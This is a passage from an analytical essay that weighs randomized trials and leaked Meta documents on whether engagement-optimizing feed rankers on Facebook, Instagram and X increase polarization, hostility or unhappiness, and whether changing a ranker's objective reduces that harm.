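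Leaked documents are better evidence about a company's oversight than about its ranker's effects. The many internal papers that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public in 2021 can show what staff knew and which proposals managers rejected. But an employee who writes that the ranker makes people angrier may be right and still has to rule out the same alternatives as anyone else. A document that reports an internal experiment deserves more weight, though outsiders usually can't check the design or find out which other results stayed inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* disagrees, arguing that none of the newer social science is substantial enough to counter the evidence from inside Meta, Facebook's owner. That argument is more persuasive about what Meta knew than about how its ranker affected users.

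Random assignment removes the problem of choice. If a coin flip decides who gets which feed, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and in a large sample the chance differences are small. Then:

effect of ranking = average outcome of the group given the ranked feed − average outcome of the group given the chronological feed

Researchers often report the result in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 s.d. would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 54th place, counting from the lowest score. Researchers also usually count people in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored the instruction. This keeps the groups comparable but tends to make the effect look smaller than it is for people who comply.

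A trial like this can support the weakest of the three claims, that the ranker does harm, but it can't show why. On the scale used earlier for grading agency, a chronological feed scores low on underspecification and goal-directedness because it follows one fixed rule. It matches the ordinary ranker on the other two traits, since both reach users without anyone's approval and neither plans ahead. Switching the ranker off therefore changes two traits of agency and the objective at the same time, so if users do better without it, the trial can't show which change helped.

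### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the default ranked feed for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

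*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the research team's own summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes how the academics worked with Meta. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

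The switch had a large effect on how people used the platforms. Participants on the default feed spent 73 percent more time there each day than the average monthly user in the US, while those on the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Chronological order therefore cut their time by about a fifth. It also changed what they saw:

| Type of content | Facebook: average share of feed | Facebook: change with chronological order | Instagram: average share of feed | Instagram: change with chronological order |
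|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes in the table are relative. The 68.8 percent rise in untrustworthy content increased its share of the Facebook feed by less than two percentage points. Facebook users on the chronological feed also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

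Guess and colleagues found that these changes had no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. They also found no significant effect on polarization over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Two companion experiments on Facebook gave similar results. In one, researchers removed every reshared post, which cut political news in the feed by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their polarization did not change significantly. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

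The studies were large enough for their null results to be good evidence against a large average effect over three months. Munger, a political scientist who doubts that the results apply to other periods, calls the statistical power of the chronological-feed experiment impressive. Individual changes in the feed could still have been harmful. The chronological feed on Facebook had fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these two changes could have canceled out.

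Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasized that the studies found no detectable impact on polarization, attitudes or beliefs. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reported that Talia Stroud, one of the project's two academic leaders, disagreed with Meta's interpretation. She and the other leader, Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people have other sources of information.

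### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed the default feed during the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. The group on the default feed was the baseline, so for part of the trial the baseline was a version of Facebook with unusually strong measures against misinformation.

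Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of views of news links. They sorted more than a thousand news sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on factual reporting. From November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 percent lower. The trial ran from September 24 to December 23, so 51 of its 91 days fell within this period. University College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, said in a news release that Meta returned to its usual ranking in March 2021.

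In the trial, the default Facebook feed had 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (equivalent to the 68.8 percent increase from the default to the chronological feed). Suppose the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the default feed by 24 percent on each of those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed. By a rough calculation, removing that effect would reduce the gap to about 32 percent. If the measures had applied throughout the trial, removing their effect would reduce it to about 22 percent. In both cases, the default feed would still have less untrustworthy content.

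The real numbers could be different. Bagchi and colleagues note that the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes is not public. The measures may also have led people to reshare fewer untrustworthy posts, which would have reduced the number of such posts in the chronological feed too.

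*Science*, which had published the trial, ran an editorial about the problem, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The researchers who ran the trial published a letter of their own, Courthouse News reported. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That is a fair defense of the wording, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system changed partway through the trial. Meta told *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project independently, said that Facebook had disclosed them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

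The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more directly than the finding about attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they have not shown that the ordinary feed polarizes anyone. But the trial is weaker evidence against polarization than it first seemed, because for more than half its length it compared the chronological feed with a ranker that Meta had adjusted to be less harmful.

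### Switching the ranker on: X in 2023

Most people in the Meta trial had used a ranked feed for years before researchers took it away. If the ranker had already changed their views, removing it for three months might not change them back. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested both turning the ranker on and turning it off on X. They did this without X's cooperation, by paying users to choose one of the two feed tabs and stay on it.

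They recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks, regardless of which one they had used before. The study therefore contains two experiments. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked feed. The first group tests the effect of switching the ranker on, and the second tests the effect of switching it off.

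The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
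| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows at least one political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All but the last of the differences in the "switched on" column are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none in the "switched off" column are. But the estimates are imprecise. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

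Testing many outcomes raises the risk that one looks significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined every question about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranker on moved the index 0.12 s.d. in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle to about 55th place in a group of 100 ranked from most liberal to most conservative. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 s.d., also in a conservative direction, whereas undoing the first effect would have moved it about 0.12 s.d. in a liberal direction. A shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference, because the "off" experiment had three times as many.

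Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. The effect on opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

#### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone who switches to the ranked feed may see posts by a conservative activist and follow that activist. The activist's posts will still appear if that person later returns to the chronological feed.

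Data from a browser extension fit this account. The extension collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent, and posts by news organizations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent.

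The researchers then looked at the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the study. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher for people who had moved to the ranked feed. Only new follows could have caused this, because the ranker doesn't select posts for a chronological feed. The groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the trial.

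No participant had the ranker switched on and then off again during the study, so the claim that its influence lasts is an inference from people who had used it for an unknown length of time. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier to influence for reasons the survey did not measure. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that personality could still explain some of it.

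#### Whether the shift counts as harm

The X trial is strong evidence that a ranker can influence political opinion. The shift was toward conservative views, but a shift in either political direction is not harmful in itself. A better argument for harm is that a company's ranking formula changed people's opinions without their knowledge, and that switching it off did not change them back. That would reduce users' autonomy whichever way their opinions moved.

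The X trial also weakens the claim that Meta's ranker never had an effect, because finding no effect from removing a ranker doesn't establish that. But the two trials studied different platforms in different years, and X's owner has different aims from Meta's. Nobody has run an experiment that switches the ranker on for Facebook users.

### Posts that provoke anger

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, published in August 2026) looked more closely at what X's ranker promotes. The researchers recruited 715 active US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample resembled the country. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and humility, and installed a browser extension that recorded both of their feeds. The researchers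 rated the values in each post and compared them with the user's own.

Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts in line with them. Replies seem to be the reason. Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but that people often replied to posts they disliked and the ranker appeared to learn more from replies than from likes. X's code from August 2026 fits this explanation because it gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, although the study's data are two years older than the code.

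Stanford HAI's summary goes further, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But the mismatch Epstein described to Gault applied only to replies, which are a small part of engagement.

The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told Gault that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to argue with posts they oppose, and that it would take further research to find out why.

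This observational study compared two feeds belonging to the same person, which is a good way to find out what the ranker promotes. But it didn't assign anyone to see more or fewer of these posts, so it can't establish that the posts made anyone angrier or worse off. The proposed loop, in which angry replies bring more posts to be angry about, is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that changed the replies or the weight the ranker gives them.

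Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring harm in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological baseline and asked users about the posts. The ranker amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. These were reactions to individual posts, though, and the same kind of comparison in the seven-week trial on X showed no lasting change in affective polarization.

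### Well-being and deactivation trials

Gauthier and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether a ranker makes people unhappy. They found no significant effect on well-being from switching it on or off, but they surveyed people after seven weeks, so they might have missed a brief bad mood after an evening of scrolling.

Trials that ask people to leave a platform altogether do find an effect. In these deactivation trials, researchers randomly choose some users to switch off their accounts for a few weeks and compare them with users who keep theirs. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* describes one such trial during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier trials. On average, leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect that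 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People who left also knew less about the news.

An average gain of 0.05 s.d. is small, but it could mean that everyone gained 0.05, or that one person in ten gained 0.5 and the others gained nothing. The second possibility would be a serious problem for millions of people on a platform of Facebook's size. The estimate could also be too high, because participants know they have left Facebook and may expect to feel better.

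Political effects of deactivation are less consistent. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. They also cite *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024), in which leaving Facebook lowered participants' reported support for Trump relative to his opponent. That effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

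Deactivating an account removes the ranker, but it also removes friends' photos, group chats, notifications and the time spent on them. Someone who feels better after leaving might have felt just as good with a chronological feed, or with half as much time on a ranked one. Deactivation trials are therefore better evidence that a platform does harm than that its ranker does. Too much screen time or unflattering comparisons with friends could also explain the improvement in well-being, and neither requires an agentic system.

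### What trials on individual users miss

The trials on Meta's platforms and X lasted between seven weeks and three months, while many people have used ranked feeds for over a decade. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side (affective polarization) may take longer to change than an opinion about a current news story. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed affective polarization on X in ten days by having a language model rerank hostile posts. A short trial's results also depend on when it ran. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its ranking at any time without researchers noticing, as Meta's emergency measures show.

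Participants were adults who agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to teenagers or to people who would refuse. They also tended to use the platforms more than most users do. In the Meta trial, even those on the less engaging chronological feed spent 37 percent more time on the platform than the average user. Gauthier and colleagues accepted only people who used X at least several times a month, and expect smaller effects among occasional users.

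**Everyone else's feed.** A trial changes the feed for some users while the platform stays the same for everyone around them. A person on a chronological feed still has friends who read ranked feeds, and still sees posts by creators who write to please the ranker. A simple model makes the problem clear:

a person's polarization = *c* + *a* × (1 if the person's own feed is ranked, 0 if not) + *b* × (share of other people whose feeds are ranked)

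Here *c* is the polarization that would exist without any ranking. Almost everyone else's feed is ranked throughout the trial, so *b* adds the same amount to both groups' averages and cancels when researchers subtract one from the other, leaving only *a*. Suppose *a* is half a point on a 100-point scale and *b* is three points. The trial would measure an effect of half a point, but switching off the ranker for everybody would reduce polarization by 3.5 points. If *b* were negative, perhaps because the ranker stops some false stories from spreading, the trial would overstate the ranker's harm.

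*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this criticism in general terms, arguing that randomized trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person but are poorly suited to outcomes such as the polarization of a whole society. This matters a great deal here because the harms that Chan and colleagues expect from feeds are mostly systemic. A trial on individual users can find a systemic harm only if part of it also shows up as a difference between users.

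Researchers could measure *b* by randomizing whole communities, for example by switching off the ranker for everyone in some cities but not others. This would not isolate the groups completely, because people have friends in other cities. The company would also have to cooperate and accept that users with chronological feeds would probably spend less time on its platform.

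## Change the objective: what happens when a feed optimizes something else

The chronological-feed experiments changed both the objective and the agency of a feed. A cleaner test keeps the ranker and changes what it maximizes. If a bad objective explains the harm, a better one should reduce it, even though the software's rankings still reach users without anyone's approval and it plans no further ahead than before. Platforms have changed their feeds' objectives several times, and since 2022 researchers have also done so, using browser extensions that rearrange a person's feed before it appears on the screen.

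### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

In 2011, YouTube's recommendations team set its algorithm to maximize clicks, according to Business Insider. Views surged, but people often abandoned videos after clicking on them. In 2012, YouTube began optimizing its suggested videos for watch time instead, a change it discussed publicly that August. It later did the same for search results, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported.

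Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos to 100 people. Twenty people click on the first, which has a misleading title, and leave after 30 seconds. Eight people click on the second and watch for five minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but the second gets 40 minutes of total watch time, compared with 10 for the first.

In its announcement, YouTube said that people were clicking less and that the time they spent watching had risen immediately. It took this as a sign that viewers were happier. But engineers had just set the software to increase watch time, so the rise shows that the software worked and is weak evidence about whether viewers were better off.

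The change is also a poor test of the objective's effect alone. YouTube wrote that it now counted the time a viewer would spend on the next video and on "successive views thereafter". If the software took later videos into account, it was planning further ahead than before, and a change in harm could have come from either the new objective or the longer planning.

Watch time also had problems as an objective. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. That December, it reported that Americans were spending an average of 70 percent less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The drop was large, but YouTube defined the category and measured the drop itself, and it did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. The company was also developing a measure called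 "quality watch time", but Fortune (2019) reported that it had not yet decided how the measure would work.

### Facebook: 30 points for a comment

Facebook's January 2018 change is better documented, thanks to the papers Frances Haugen made public. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the News Feed would favor posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Internally, Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

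Facebook had two reasons for the change. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that internal memos also show staff were worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017.

The staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes how they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and combined the answers with data from internal experiments. They gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a reply to an event invitation 15 points. A "significant" comment, which had to contain at least five different words or similar units, earned 30. The company could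 then multiply the total by a number that reflected how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

These weights did not depend on tone. A furious comment from a friend earned the same 30 points as a kind one, and a stranger's insult earned 9.

Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The effect on time spent is unclear. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the News Feed rose. The two accounts may rely on different measures or periods.

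Staff soon warned of side effects. According to a November 2018 memo, links with more negative comments got more clicks. Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even split between positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative. Parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but several in different countries made similar complaints.

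Staff also tested a narrower change. Under the 2018 weights, a post rose in the feed if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a memo, would not launch the change if it involved "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company knew how to improve the objective but held back partly to protect the old one, so this was also a failure of oversight.

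#### The angry reaction

Facebook gave the angry emoji five times the weight of a like in 2017, four times in 2018, and one and a half times in 2020, then cut it to zero that September (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). When it made that cut, it also raised "love" and "sad" to twice the weight of a like.

That article's headline suggests that Facebook rewarded anger in particular. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the fivefold weight applied to all five new reactions. Figures from a 2020 document support this objection. It counted 429 million angry reactions a week, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At the original weights, these would be worth about 2 billion, 55 billion and 63 billion points. Anger contributed little to the total, but Facebook's data scientists found it much more often on misinformation and low-quality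 political news.

An invented example shows how the new weights could affect two posts, a photo of a cousin's graduation and a news story about a tax rise. It uses the reaction weights from early 2018 and late 2020, keeps a significant comment at 30 points in both periods, and leaves out the multipliers for closeness.

| Reaction | Photo: probability | Photo: points, early 2018 | Photo: points, late 2020 | Tax story: probability | Tax story: points, early 2018 | Tax story: points, late 2020 |
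|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Love | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Significant comment | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Score** | | **0.85** | **0.61** | | **0.90** | **0.40** |

The tax story ranks first under the 2018 weights and second under the 2020 weights, even though the predictions are the same. But if the probability of a comment on the tax story were 0.02 instead of 0.01, it would score 0.70 under the 2020 weights and stay first. People who are angry enough to click an emoji may also be angry enough to write a comment, so removing the reward for the emoji can leave anger rewarded through the larger weight on comments.

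Penalties can fail for a similar reason. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post that its software flagged as harmful. According to Merrill and Oremus, the average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the platform stayed the same. This is some support for the bad-objective account, although the published reports don't give the size of the improvement.

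### When other things change too

Much of the public evidence about Facebook compares periods before and after a change. Hagey and Horwitz cite an estimate by Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political and social pages rose by 43 percent in 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, which came before the new weights and could have made people ruder under any ranking.

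A better estimate compares the change over time in two groups:

effect of the new ranking = (after − before, with the new ranking) − (after − before, with the old ranking)

Suppose insults rise from 100 to 143 per 10,000 comments among users with the new ranking, and from 100 to 130 among similar users who keep the old one. The new ranking then accounts for 13 of the 43 extra insults. If insults had instead risen to 150 under the old ranking, the new one would have prevented 7, even though insults rose among its users. This comparison assumes that insults would have changed by the same amount in both groups if both had kept the old ranking, which random assignment makes much more likely.

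The encouraging finding about the angry emoji has the same weakness. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting one-character comments, each of which had counted for as much as 15 likes. It also took its emergency measures around the November election. Merrill and Oremus do not say whether the data scientists compared randomly chosen groups of users. If the scientists did, the finding deserves much more weight than one based on comparing one month with the next.

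### What people click on and what they want

The bad-objective account is that a ranker promotes harmful posts because it maximizes engagement. This may happen because people react to posts they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each feed and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets also expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

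The researchers then simulated a different objective. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed.

However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and people's feelings toward either side did not differ significantly from those after reading the ranked feed. An objective based on what users say they want could therefore give them a more pleasant feed that challenges them less. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostile content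 without making the feed more one-sided.

This part of the study was exploratory, and half of the small pool of tweets came from the engagement ranker. The simulation also used people's actual answers, but a live ranker would have to predict those answers for millions of posts, and platforms seldom ask users what they want to see.

*Toxic content as a source of engagement.* *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested how engagement changes when hostile posts are hidden, which Milli and colleagues could not do because they compared feeds at a single moment. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly heavy desktop users, for six weeks in the summer of 2022, according to ProMarket (2025). For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube if a model predicted that more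 than three in ten people would consider them toxic.

The extension hid about 7 percent of what these users would have seen and cut the average toxicity score by 73 percent. Their time on Facebook fell by 9.2 percent, or 1.3 minutes a day, and they saw 27 percent fewer ads there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose some of its users' time to a competitor that keeps such posts.

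Hiding posts also shortens a feed, which could by itself reduce the time people spend on it. To check, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they weren't paid extra to do so. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, but this did not hold for posts that were merely profane. A click on a hateful post may therefore be a poor sign that someone is glad to have seen it.

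### Reranking posts to reduce hostility

If engagement ranking promotes hostile posts, ranking them lower might improve how people feel about their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024.

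The researchers looked for eight features in political posts, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A language model scored each post in real time, and a browser extension treated any post with at least four of the features as hostile. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, another group had extra hostile posts added to their feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

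X's ranker kept running, and the extension in effect added a large penalty or bonus to the ranker's scores. The system as a whole therefore optimized a different objective with about the same agency.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party after the week, on a 100-degree scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |
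| Sadness while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All these effects on feelings are statistically significant, but the estimates of warmth are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in polarization in the United States. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't imply that the effects of a week of reranking last three years. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

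About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects in opposite directions also make the result more convincing. The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but not how many of those posts were there because of X's objective. In an exploratory analysis, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts got more than nonpolitical ones. An engagement ranker might therefore spread hostility partly by showing people more politics of every kind.

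#### Five rankers, three platforms, six months

Piccardi and colleagues tested one change on one platform for a week. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to a control group with the platforms' ordinary rankings. Each alternative ranker changed the feeds on all three platforms for the people assigned to it.

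| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 s.d. |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
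| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from credible sources with a range of political views | −0.044 s.d. |
| **All five combined** | | **−0.027 s.d.** |

The combined effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as they became slightly warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own. General trust in other people also rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

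The researchers had planned the combined comparison in advance, which guards against picking the best of many results. But they had listed ten main outcomes, and this one was significant only at the 5 percent level. Even if none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, the chance of at least one reaching that level would be 40 percent. Still, the estimates for all five rankers point in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

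Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only about 55 percent kept it for the week required to count in the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely. However, people willing to keep such an extension for months may differ from other users.

**Side effects.** An index of people's experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people, that posts challenging stereotypes may be unpleasant to read, and that both rankers may have displaced posts that users valued. The researchers found no significant effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

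Add News thus reduced polarization but made people's experience worse. Whether it improved the objective depends on whose interests count. A misspecified objective can fail to match what users want or what the public wants, and changing it to better match one may make it a worse match for the other.

### What a better objective costs the platform

A company might keep a harmful objective because every alternative would lose users. The toxic-content trial suggests some loss, but other evidence is mixed. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

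The increase on X is less surprising given that X's ranker maximizes predicted reactions rather than time on the platform. Even if that ranker is very good at producing replies, another can keep people reading longer.

Reports of the Piccardi experiment also differ. The 2024 version found no significant effect on time, likes or reshares. *Science* published a revised version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. According to The Decoder, participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A trial described by Northwestern University (2026) ranked posts to reduce the influence of extreme users, and found that people saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much.

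Together, these results suggest that changing a feed's objective modestly reduces the time people spend on the platform, by an amount that varies across platforms. Losing a few tenths of a minute a day may still matter to a company that shows ads to billions of people, which helps explain why Facebook was slow to change weights that its own staff had criticized.

### How to read the small effects

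The share of harm that a bad objective explains is a fraction:

share explained = harm removed by the better objective ÷ total harm done by the ranker

The trial by Stray and colleagues shows roughly how much the new rankers reduced polarization, but nobody knows how much engagement ranking had raised it. If engagement ranking had raised polarization by 0.03 s.d., the new rankers removed nine-tenths of the harm. If it had raised polarization by 0.3 s.d., they removed less than a tenth. The small effect could therefore mean that the objective explains nearly all of a small harm or a small part of a large one.

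A successful remedy also doesn't establish the cause. Inserting good news stories might offset hostility that people picked up from television. The argument that a bad objective causes hostility rests on two findings. Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues found that such posts make people feel colder toward the other party. The chronological-feed experiments weaken this argument because they tested both steps together and found no significant effect on affective polarization.

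These findings can be reconciled if the effect is proportional to the share of hostile posts removed. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91 percent of hostile posts, and warmth rose by 2.1 degrees. Switching to a feed with a fifth fewer hostile posts would then raise warmth by about half a degree, which is hard to detect even with thousands of participants. On that reading, engagement ranking does polarize people, but only a little over the length of a trial.

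The true effect of a new objective could be larger than the experiments suggest. Stray and colleagues changed feeds only on desktop computers, and accepted participants who did as little as 30 percent of their social media use on them. If the effect grew in proportion to use, changing every feed that such a person sees would reduce polarization by at most about 0.09 s.d., which is three times the measured effect but still small.

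A platform-wide change would also alter what people post. In the toxic-content trial, users whose feeds hid toxic posts wrote posts that were 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter. If every feed changed, all users would also see these milder posts, and politicians would have less to gain from attacks. But people adapt to new objectives too. Facebook gave points for comments to reward conversation, and some users learned to collect them by typing a single period.

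Researchers reduced harm by changing the objective, without making the software less agentic. This is the most useful result for the claim about agency, because it shows that a bad objective is at least part of the reason ordinary rankers spread hostility. These rankers do almost no planning, though, so the experiments can't show how much worse the same objective would be in a system that looks further ahead.

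## Keep the objective and change the planning: recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

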